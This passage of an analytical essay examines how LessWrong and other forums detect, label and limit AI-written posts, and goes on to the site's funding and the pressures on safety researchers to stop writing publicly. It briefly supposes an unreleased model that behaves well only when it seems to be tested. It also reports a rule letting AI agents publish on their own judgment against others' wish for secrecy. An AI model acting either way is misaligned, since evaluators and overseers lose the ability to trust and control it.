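| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI-written posts, all flagged | 740 | 60 |
| Human-written posts | 260 | 940 |
| Human-written posts flagged by mistake | 0.65 | 2.35 |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | 0.09% | 3.8% |

A flag on an established user's post is about 40 times as likely to be wrong, even though the program is equally accurate for both groups. Moderators therefore have good reason to read these posts themselves before rejecting them.

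The bigger uncertainty is that the error rate for old LessWrong posts may not apply to what newcomers write now. People who read chatbots' prose every day may pick up its habits, and people writing in a second language may rely on stock phrases and formal constructions that are also common in chatbots' prose. The old posts have also been public for years, so Pangram's makers may have used some of them as training examples of human writing, which would have made the test easier than it seems.

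A test of African writers, described in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb 2026), is more relevant. An article in the *Pan African Review* had argued that detectors are biased against Africans because they have learned to write careful, grammatical English. A blogger called Cremieux then ran 150 of the magazine's articles from before 2024 through Pangram, which flagged none. The flagged share began to rise in 2024 and increased sharply over the next two years. This is good evidence against a large bias, but 150 articles can only rule out an error rate above about 2%. At that rate, one in 50 honest writers would still have a post rejected. Magazine writers are also probably more practised than many newcomers to a forum, and the worry about training data applies to these articles too.

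It would be better to ask newcomers, including some who write in a second language, to write something new while someone watches. LessWrong's latest editor regularly saves versions of a draft, so an honest writer who used it might also be able to show moderators how the post developed.

None of these tests measures how much AI writing Pangram misses, and some of the posts it passes may be AI-written. In the discussion of LessWrong's 2025 policy, one commenter said that generated submissions had become much harder to recognise over the previous month or two and expected recognition to soon fail. That was too pessimistic, at least for software, since Pangram was still flagging most new users' posts at the end of 2026.

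### Blocks, labels, bans and limits

LessWrong's 2025 policy tried to restore effort as a filter by requiring a minimum amount of it. Established users who wrote with AI help had to spend at least one minute per 50 words (half an hour for a 1,500-word post), check and vouch for everything in the post, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. First-time writers could not use AI text at all. Nobody could check how long an author had spent, and the style rule became a ban on AI writing in practice. The staff admit they enforced it fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

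In March 2026 LessWrong replaced the time limit with labels. Authors can include as much AI writing as they like, but they must put it in a block that names the model or in a marked section that readers can fold away. The rule covers text that a model wrote and a person edited, as well as text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. It doesn't cover light editing, code, or facts and arguments that the author found with a model's help and put into their own words. Habryka explained that changing a few separate sentences counts as light editing, but rewriting several in a row does not. The software rejects a post if the text outside these blocks scores too high on the detector, even if the author is an established member. New users can use the blocks, but a first post that consists mostly of AI text is unlikely to be accepted.

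Many readers missed the first block, which had a different typeface and small markers at each end. One thought it contained a single sentence. Habryka had made it subtle on purpose, because a glaring label would discourage authors from using it. He wanted curious readers to be able to check a passage, but several commenters wanted a warning they could not miss. Another moderator would have preferred the blocks to look like quotations, so that people skimming a post would not mistake them for the author's words.

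The EA Forum first asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of their posts. Careful authors disclosed more than they needed to, such as using AI for research. Others claimed at the top of low-effort generated posts that they had substantially edited them. In July 2026 the forum therefore started labelling posts automatically by their Pangram score. A post gets either no label or one of three, from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label, and authors can dispute a label.

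This labeling is milder than LessWrong's system, because a mistake gives the post a misleading label but doesn't make the author lose it. It also means honest people don't have to judge their own writing. But authors can see the label while a post is still a draft, so someone who wants to hide AI writing can keep changing it until the label disappears.

Hacker News has the simplest rule, a ban on generated comments. This suits a site where people come to talk to one another, and it leaves no room for argument in borderline cases. But the ban is hard to enforce. Many comments are shorter than 100 words, the length of the shortest passages Ruby tested, so the evidence that Pangram rarely makes mistakes doesn't cover them.

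The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 2026, a rule that doesn't require detecting AI-written text. The limit restores some of the old deterrent to submitting thin papers, because each one takes a place that could have gone to a good one. A similar limit would probably help LessWrong less, because much of the trouble there comes from newcomers, and a thousand of them could each send in one post without reaching the limit.

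### Who stands behind the words

Moderators' main practical complaint about AI writing is that there is so much of it and most of it is bad. There is also an argument that would apply if it were rare and well written. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay by a LessWrong member called TsviBT, argues roughly as follows:

1. People read one another's words largely to learn what somebody else thinks and why.
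2. A person who makes a claim stakes some reputation on it. Others can ask for the reasons, trace where the information came from, and remember later whether it was true.
3. A language model has no such thinking behind its text, so there is nobody to question or hold responsible.
4. People should therefore not publish a model's text as if someone had written it.

TsviBT illustrates the second step with a dispute. Carol tells David that Alice is a liar, and Bob tells him that Alice is a cheat. If David asks them how they know, he may find that both relied on Eve, so he has one witness instead of two. Generated text makes this checking difficult because it mixes claims from many places without attribution.

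The third step is the most controversial, and LessWrong's policy doesn't depend on it. Even if a model has a mind, its words are not the testimony of the person who posts them. When a reader asks why the author is so confident about a sentence, the author may reread it and find that he isn't. This can also happen when a model edits a draft, because it may add a qualification or swap a word in a way that changes the meaning, and tired authors miss such changes.

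People can take responsibility for words they did not write, as a minister does when reading out a speechwriter's speech. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a post as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator replied that people were surprisingly bad at judging whether this was true, and that many high-karma members got it wrong too, though less often than newcomers. He was willing to let authors ask for an exception before publishing.

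Nanda often dictates a rough draft, gives a model the recording and samples of his earlier writing, then edits the result. Under his reading of the new rule, several of his most popular posts would have needed AI labels. He said he would have broken the rule or put them on a personal blog. LessWrong had already lost many of its writers to personal blogs. The moderators answered that tidying dictation was fine if the later editing was light, and that the detector had scored all four posts he listed at zero. The decision was sensible, but a newcomer who read only the policy would probably have reached Nanda's conclusion without knowing they could ask.

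Translation is harder to fit into the rule. A person may work out an argument in Portuguese and use a model to translate it into English. The English wording then comes entirely from the model, although all the thinking is the author's. Neither LessWrong's definition nor the EA Forum's advice mentions this case, but the EA Forum does recommend AI to non-native speakers for correcting grammar and even for redrafting a whole post, as long as readers know. TsviBT argues that anyone who has investigated a subject properly could write something better than the model's version. That is probably true of most practised writers, but not of everyone with something worth saying.

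The testimony argument is also a poor guide to accuracy. LessWrong allows authors to research a post with AI if they write it in their own words, so they can sincerely repeat a model's mistakes. Staff featured a post about solar storms that relied on AI-assisted research, and one member later reported that an expert had called most of its plasma physics wrong. A moderator accepted that the post probably contained more errors than he would have wanted, but still thought that its main point was sound and that critics were wrong to focus on the use of AI. Some readers would rather be warned about unchecked AI research than about AI prose.

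In the opposite case, the research is good but AI wrote the report. If a computer has checked a proof, it doesn't much matter whether the mathematician who posts it could have explained every line. LessWrong does not forbid such work, but Nanda expected to treat a block labelled as AI-generated as probably worthless, and others said they skip such blocks. A researcher may spend weeks on work that readers dismiss along with the rest. This problem will grow as models improve. For now, researchers with good results can usually avoid it by writing a page themselves about what they found and how they checked it, and putting the generated details in a block underneath.

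### Leaving it to votes

Several members wanted LessWrong to let votes decide whether a post was good, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it. This would avoid penalizing useful posts because AI wrote them. Voting might also be fairer to newcomers whose posts the AI detector had flagged by mistake.

People have to read a post before they can vote sensibly, and it takes them a while to notice that a generated post is empty. If 100 readers each spend five minutes on one before it sinks, they lose more than eight hours in total, whereas a moderator could have rejected it in five minutes. Readers who vote after a quick look make matters worse because they judge the post by its polish. In 2025 a commenter on LessWrong pointed to a post that had received more than 70 votes and spent several hours on Hacker News's front page, although he thought it was vapid and obviously AI-written. Voting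 also works badly when there is too much to read. On Slashdot, moderators never scored most of the comments that arrived late in a discussion, and a flood of generated posts could leave good ones unread in the same way.

One LessWrong member proposed that each AI model should post from an account in its own name and gain or lose karma like anyone else, so that readers could learn which models to trust. But companies replace their models every few months, so a model's reputation would soon be out of date, and two people can prompt the same model to argue opposite things. Under LessWrong's present rules, an AI agent must normally work with a person who puts real thought into the post and vouches for it. An agent may post alone only if it knows something that isn't widely known and has good reason to think that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects, even if somebody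 would prefer to keep the information secret.

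## What the comparison predicts for the places where AI safety is discussed

LessWrong can turn away most AI-written submissions because it pays people to review them, and it can pay them only while donors keep giving. The site could therefore end if it ran out of money, and the histories of the other communities suggest it could also end if its best writers stopped posting there. Either event would hurt AI safety more than most fields, because so much of the field's public discussion takes place on LessWrong and on a second site that the same people run.

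### Where people discuss AI safety

LessWrong had about 4.2 million users in 2025, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, but some of them were AI agents browsing the web. Lightcone suspects that these agents made the year's growth look about twice as large as it was. If so, page views rose by about a third instead of 65%.

The Alignment Forum is smaller and stricter. Only invited researchers can post there, though anyone can read their posts and discuss the copies on LessWrong. Lightcone built it because the field had depended on private conversations with a few people, mainly at MIRI and around the researcher Paul Christiano. Lightcone estimated that an outsider in 2017 needed more than 200 hours with the public material to start contributing, if that was possible at all, and that 20 to 30 hours of reading could be enough by 2020. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind agreed that the forum had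 improved the field's teaching materials, but only from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

Whatever closed LessWrong would probably close the Alignment Forum too. The EA Forum is a better backup because it has its own staff, though it has become less active and its members write about charity and careers as well as AI.

Several of the most widely read writers on AI, including Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, publish on Substack. They compete with LessWrong less than one might expect, because Mowshowitz's posts also appear there and Alexander's *Open Thread 413* on Astral Codex Ten publicized Lightcone's appeal for donations. Less famous bloggers need the forum more. Lorxus (2026) explains in *Lorxus Does Budget Inkhaven For a Third Time* that he reposts his blog to LessWrong partly because nobody will comment otherwise.

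X, formerly Twitter, is faster and has a far larger audience. Researchers use it to announce papers and argue about them, but arguments there are hard to find a month later, and X's owner, Elon Musk, also controls an AI company. Journals and conferences keep a permanent record and send papers to reviewers, which takes time. One LessWrong member who had studied philosophy found that an academic paper took ten times as long to write as a post. The paper then took years to publish, and more years passed before anyone he didn't know replied.

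AI companies also have internal chat channels, documents and seminars, and outsiders can't count what people write in them. Some of the best-informed discussion is probably there, because the companies employ many safety researchers and have unreleased models for them to study.

### A forecast from the five histories

The comparison suggests a forecast for LessWrong:

1. Venues with a steady owner and paid moderators have outlasted those without.
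2. Losing core contributors does more harm than gaining newcomers.
3. LessWrong has a committed owner and paid moderators, but it relies on a small number of unpaid writers who have other things to do.
4. So if LessWrong fails, the likeliest causes are a loss of funding, which would take away the owner and moderators, or a loss of writers. Crowding is a less likely cause.

Not all five communities support the first two premises:

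| | Steady owner and paid moderators helped | Losing writers did more harm than newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet | Partly: nobody could ban spammers, but discussion lasted nearly 20 years | Unclear: newcomers, spam and the web arrived within a few years of one another |
| Slashdot | Partly: it had paid editors, but its owners kept changing | No: faster sites drew readers away |
| Hacker News | Yes | Unclear: it has had no comparable loss of writers |
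| Blog networks | No: they have no common owner and still exist | Yes for ScienceBlogs, though blogs everywhere were losing readers |
| LessWrong | Yes: it emptied when nobody was in charge and recovered with a staff | Yes |

Usenet counts against the first premise because people held discussions there from 1980 until the late 1990s, about as long as LessWrong has existed. ScienceBlogs counts against it more strongly, since its owner made a decision that drove its writers out. An owner seems to help most when it wants the site for some reason other than advertising revenue, as Y Combinator does with Hacker News. Even that pattern may confuse cause and effect, because a thriving site can attract a patron more easily.

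The second premise applies best to places where members write what the others come to read. LessWrong depends on members who will spend a weekend writing an essay, while Hacker News can lose an excellent commenter and still have the whole web to link to.

The premises also depend on each other. Newcomers did little lasting harm to NoSleep, the horror-story forum on Reddit, because its moderators and software were ready for them. If Lightcone had to dismiss its moderators, LessWrong would have to stop accepting new members or let in many AI-written posts. People might then blame crowding for a collapse that began with a budget shortfall.

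LessWrong probably has room to grow as long as it keeps its moderators. Oliver Habryka points out that Hacker News handles almost a hundred times as many submissions a day with the same ranking method. This comparison is too favourable, because readers can judge most links faster than a long post, but LessWrong could grow a great deal and still be much smaller than Hacker News.

### Who pays for LessWrong

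Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, used to fund LessWrong. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support* describes grants of $4.5 million over two years, and its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* describes another $2.96 million over two years. The second amount included $370,000 that the foundation called an "exit grant", for work other than LessWrong and new projects.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. His foundation, Good Ventures, later withdrew from this area. Moskovitz has criticised rationalists' habit of "decoupling", or judging an idea apart from its social context. He thought it made room for things he did not want to support. He wrote that he couldn't control the effective altruism movement's norms but could control whether he fuelled them. Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone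 for Open Philanthropy, still thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety. Good Ventures' withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of how useful Open Philanthropy's staff thought the site was.

Other sources of funding have limits too. Lightcone wrote in December 2025 that programmes funding AI safety usually pay for research but not for the places where researchers talk. Its remaining large institutional supporter was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund expected to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, but about half of its grant recommenders have had to stand aside when Lightcone applied because they were friends with Lightcone's staff. Tallinn had also helped Lightcone pay for a settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate. In return, he planned to withhold half of any future grants to Lightcone until he had withheld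 $1.29 million, so Lightcone must win $2.58 million in grants to clear the debt.

Advertising would cover little of LessWrong's cost, which is more than $1 million a year. Lightcone estimated that 20 million page views a year, at about $2 per thousand, would bring in $40,000.

Lightcone therefore turned to individual donors. It hoped to raise $3 million for 2026 and had less than a month's money in the bank. By August 2026 its donation page showed $1,458,355 from 69 supporters, an average of about $21,000 each. That is about $58,000 above the $1.4 million shutdown threshold and $542,000 short of the $2 million it needed for the year. Lightcone also accepts shares and large cryptocurrency gifts directly, so it may have raised more than the page shows. But without its few largest donors, the total on the page would have been below the threshold.

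The previous appeal had also fallen short. Lightcone was trying to raise $3 million, partly to cover an interest payment it had postponed, and raised just over $2 million. Grants in the middle of 2025 covered the difference. An organisation can survive many years like this, but the risk adds up. If the chance of closing in any year is $q$, the chance of surviving the four years to the end of 2030 is

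$$(1-q)^4.$$

With a 5% risk of failure each year, the chance of surviving four years is about 81%. With a 10% risk it is 66%, and with 20% it is 41%. An annual risk between 5% and 10% seems reasonable, because Lightcone has found the money every time so far and has a new source of income.

That source is a platform for distributing grants. Habryka launched it in July 2026 in *Lightcone Commons*, and it charges donors 3% of what they give to other people's projects. He expected the first round to distribute about $20 million, with another round every three months. A $20 million round would bring in $600,000 in fees, or $2.4 million a year if every round was that large. This is more than Lightcone said it needed for 2026, though large donors pay less and running the platform also costs money. According to Lightcone Commons, the first round's grants had been decided by November. In December,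 *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) featured the platform prominently in its advice to donors.

Moskovitz was expected to put about $5 million into that first round. At the full rate, he would pay $150,000 in fees to an organisation that his main foundation no longer funds. He has also started giving more to organisations close to LessWrong. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI missed its $6 million target and then received $2.9 million from one donor and $10 million from Moskovitz.

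The fees could make LessWrong more secure but also harder to trust. Habryka guessed in 2025 that Anthropic's employees might soon be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year. If some of them used the platform, LessWrong's owner would earn fees from people whose employer the site's members often criticise. LessWrong could copy Hacker News, whose moderators say they intervene less in discussions that criticise its owner.

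### Critics of Lightcone

Some of Lightcone's critics doubt that LessWrong needs this much money. One calculated that Lightcone was spending $1.4 million on six salaries, or about $230,000 each, and suggested halving them. Lightcone replies that it aims to pay about 70% of what its staff could earn in industry. Mikhail Samin, who advised people not to donate, argued that running the site costs much less than Lightcone spends. He also said he knew people who regretted donating after learning more about Lightcone's policies.

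Part of the disagreement is about what Lightcone is for. It runs both LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley that took in about $3.2 million in 2025 and cost $3.6 million. A research training programme that had paid Lighthaven about $1.2 million that year was moving to its own building. A bad year for conferences could therefore close LessWrong even if the forum's own costs had not changed. One critic wanted Lightcone to split so that people could support Lighthaven without supporting LessWrong.

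That critic also doubted that LessWrong was better for the community than separate blogs. He thought it took much of its activity from them and that its weighted votes encouraged groupthink. On this view, closing LessWrong would do little harm, because its writers would start Substacks. Some would, but Lorxus's experience suggests that others would lose most of their readers.

LessWrong could run on less money, since volunteers maintained it for years before 2017. But the site declined badly during that period, and volunteers today would also have to deal with AI-written posts. Habryka has said he probably would not want to run it on a much smaller budget, though he would find somewhere for its content. The Centre for Effective Altruism has a team that knows much of the code, so a new owner would not have to start from nothing.

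LessWrong also depends heavily on Habryka. *My 2025 donations so far* attributes a $100,000 gift to Lightcone mainly to the donor's respect for Habryka's thinking and judgement, while Samin's advice against donating was partly a criticism of Habryka's conduct. If Habryka left, Lightcone might win over a few critics but lose some of the donors who had kept it open.

### Why researchers may stop writing in public

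In the 2010s LessWrong lost many core contributors to research jobs and personal blogs. Research jobs are more tempting now because AI companies pay well and their researchers can study models that outsiders have never seen. Colleagues may also be a more useful audience than strangers on a forum, since they can change how the company trains its next model.

Confidentiality is a separate problem. Suppose a researcher at an AI company discovers that an unreleased model behaves well only when it seems to be under test. A post about this could be one of the most important of the year, but the company may not let anyone publish it until the model is out, or ever. The researcher may write as much as before, but only for colleagues.

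Fear can also keep people quiet about things they are allowed to say. In October 2026 the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

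Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, but the answer may make little difference to how the remaining colleagues behave. If they aren't sure when OpenAI would treat talking to an evaluator as mishandling secrets, they will probably avoid even some conversations that it allows. An employee gains little from writing a careful post on LessWrong, so even a small fear of dismissal could stop them from writing one.

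Some people do speak publicly. The three researchers wrote a letter, and MIRI mentions that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and that AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees have called for a possible slowdown. But signing a letter with a thousand other people is safer than publishing a criticism alone, and people don't explain experiments or answer objections in such a letter. People who resign can write more freely, but their knowledge soon goes out of date.

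Writers who join AI companies don't always leave LessWrong. Lightcone says that a substantial fraction of Anthropic's leaders read the site or write for it. Companies also have reasons to publish safety research, such as attracting recruits. And the field is growing, so public writing could increase even if researchers become more secretive. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers write in public. If the field triples and the share who write in public halves, 450 will do so.

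The total would not show a change in who was writing. Researchers who trust the companies are more likely to join them, while those who don't are more likely to stay outside and keep posting. Public discussion could then become more hostile to the companies, and private discussion more favourable, without anybody changing their mind. This is the version of evaporative cooling that Yudkowsky described, and LessWrong mostly escaped it in the 2010s. It may be less likely to escape this time, because people on the site disagree about AI companies, and that disagreement affects who goes to work for them.

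### Objections to the forecast

The five communities are a biased sample. People remember them because they grew large, so the comparison leaves out forums that had a devoted owner and closed anyway. The sample is also very small. If a premise had nothing to do with how communities fare, and each case had an even chance of fitting it, at least four of the five would still fit 19% of the time, and neither premise has four clear fits. The studies of Reddit and Wikipedia cover many more communities, but they are mostly about newcomers and turnover, not owners. A better test of the first premise would be to record who owned and moderated a few hundred forums that were active in 2010, then check which were still active in 2020.

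None of the five communities had to cope with its main subject becoming a matter of world politics. MIRI writes that it has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, but that policymakers have only recently become aware of the danger. One of Lightcone's donors expected LessWrong to matter less because people now have so many other places to discuss AI. The website for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future that Lightcone helped present, had about 5 million users in 2025, more than LessWrong had.

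The attention probably makes LessWrong less likely to lose funding, since more donors care about AI safety, but more likely to lose writers, since they have more places to go and more to lose by speaking. It also creates a danger that the forecast leaves out. Habryka expects that as more money is at stake, ideas that spread easily will start to dominate the discussion. LessWrong could have plenty of money and busy writers and still become a place where people campaign instead of trying to find out what is true, and the usual activity figures would not show the change.

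The objection that a field can outlive any of its venues is correct. Usenet's users found other places to talk, and the rationalist community survived the emptying of LessWrong. If LessWrong closed, AI safety researchers would still have their jobs, conferences and contacts, but newcomers would lose more. Anna Salamon argued for a single place to talk mostly because it would help researchers build on one another's work. The Alignment Forum's history suggests that open venues matter at least as much for letting people into the field. If discussion moved back into private channels, learning the subject could again depend on knowing the right people.

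### What to look for by 2030

The forecast says how LessWrong is likely to fail if it does fail. If the site is thriving at the end of 2030, that will not show that the forecast was wrong, so it is useful to have signs that don't depend on a collapse:

| What to measure | Would support the forecast | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone's reserves and number of moderators | Activity falls after cuts in either | Activity holds up for two years after large cuts |
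| Posts and comments by the 50 authors who earned the most karma in 2025 | Other members write less in the year after many of these authors stop | Other members write as much as before |
| Number of new members each month | Large intakes have little effect on established authors | Established authors leave after large intakes, although moderation is as well funded as before |

Some of the top 50 authors will stop posting for ordinary reasons, so a count of departures needs a baseline. Researchers could compare how many of the top 50 from 2021 were still posting in 2025 with how many of the top 50 from 2025 are still posting in 2029. If 30 of the first group stayed but only 15 of the second, something new is driving or drawing writers away.

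To find out whether the companies are responsible, researchers could follow people who join them and similar people who join universities or non-profits. Suppose both groups published 12 public posts a year before changing jobs. If those at companies now publish five and the others nine, the estimate would be that changing jobs reduces output by three posts a year and working at a company reduces it by another four. The estimate of four would be too high if people who already planned to write less were more likely to choose a company.

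A survey could show whether the field had outgrown LessWrong. In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked about 350 people, many of them doing work it considered promising, what had influenced them most. LessWrong received about 40 mentions, compared with 45 for Yudkowsky's writing, which was counted separately, and 125 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. These people had mostly had good experiences of the field, so their answers can't show whom LessWrong put off. But asking the same question in 2029, only of people who had entered AI safety since 2026, would show whether newcomers still learn from the site. If hardly any of them mention it while its traffic remains high, the field will have outgrown LessWrong even though many people still read it.
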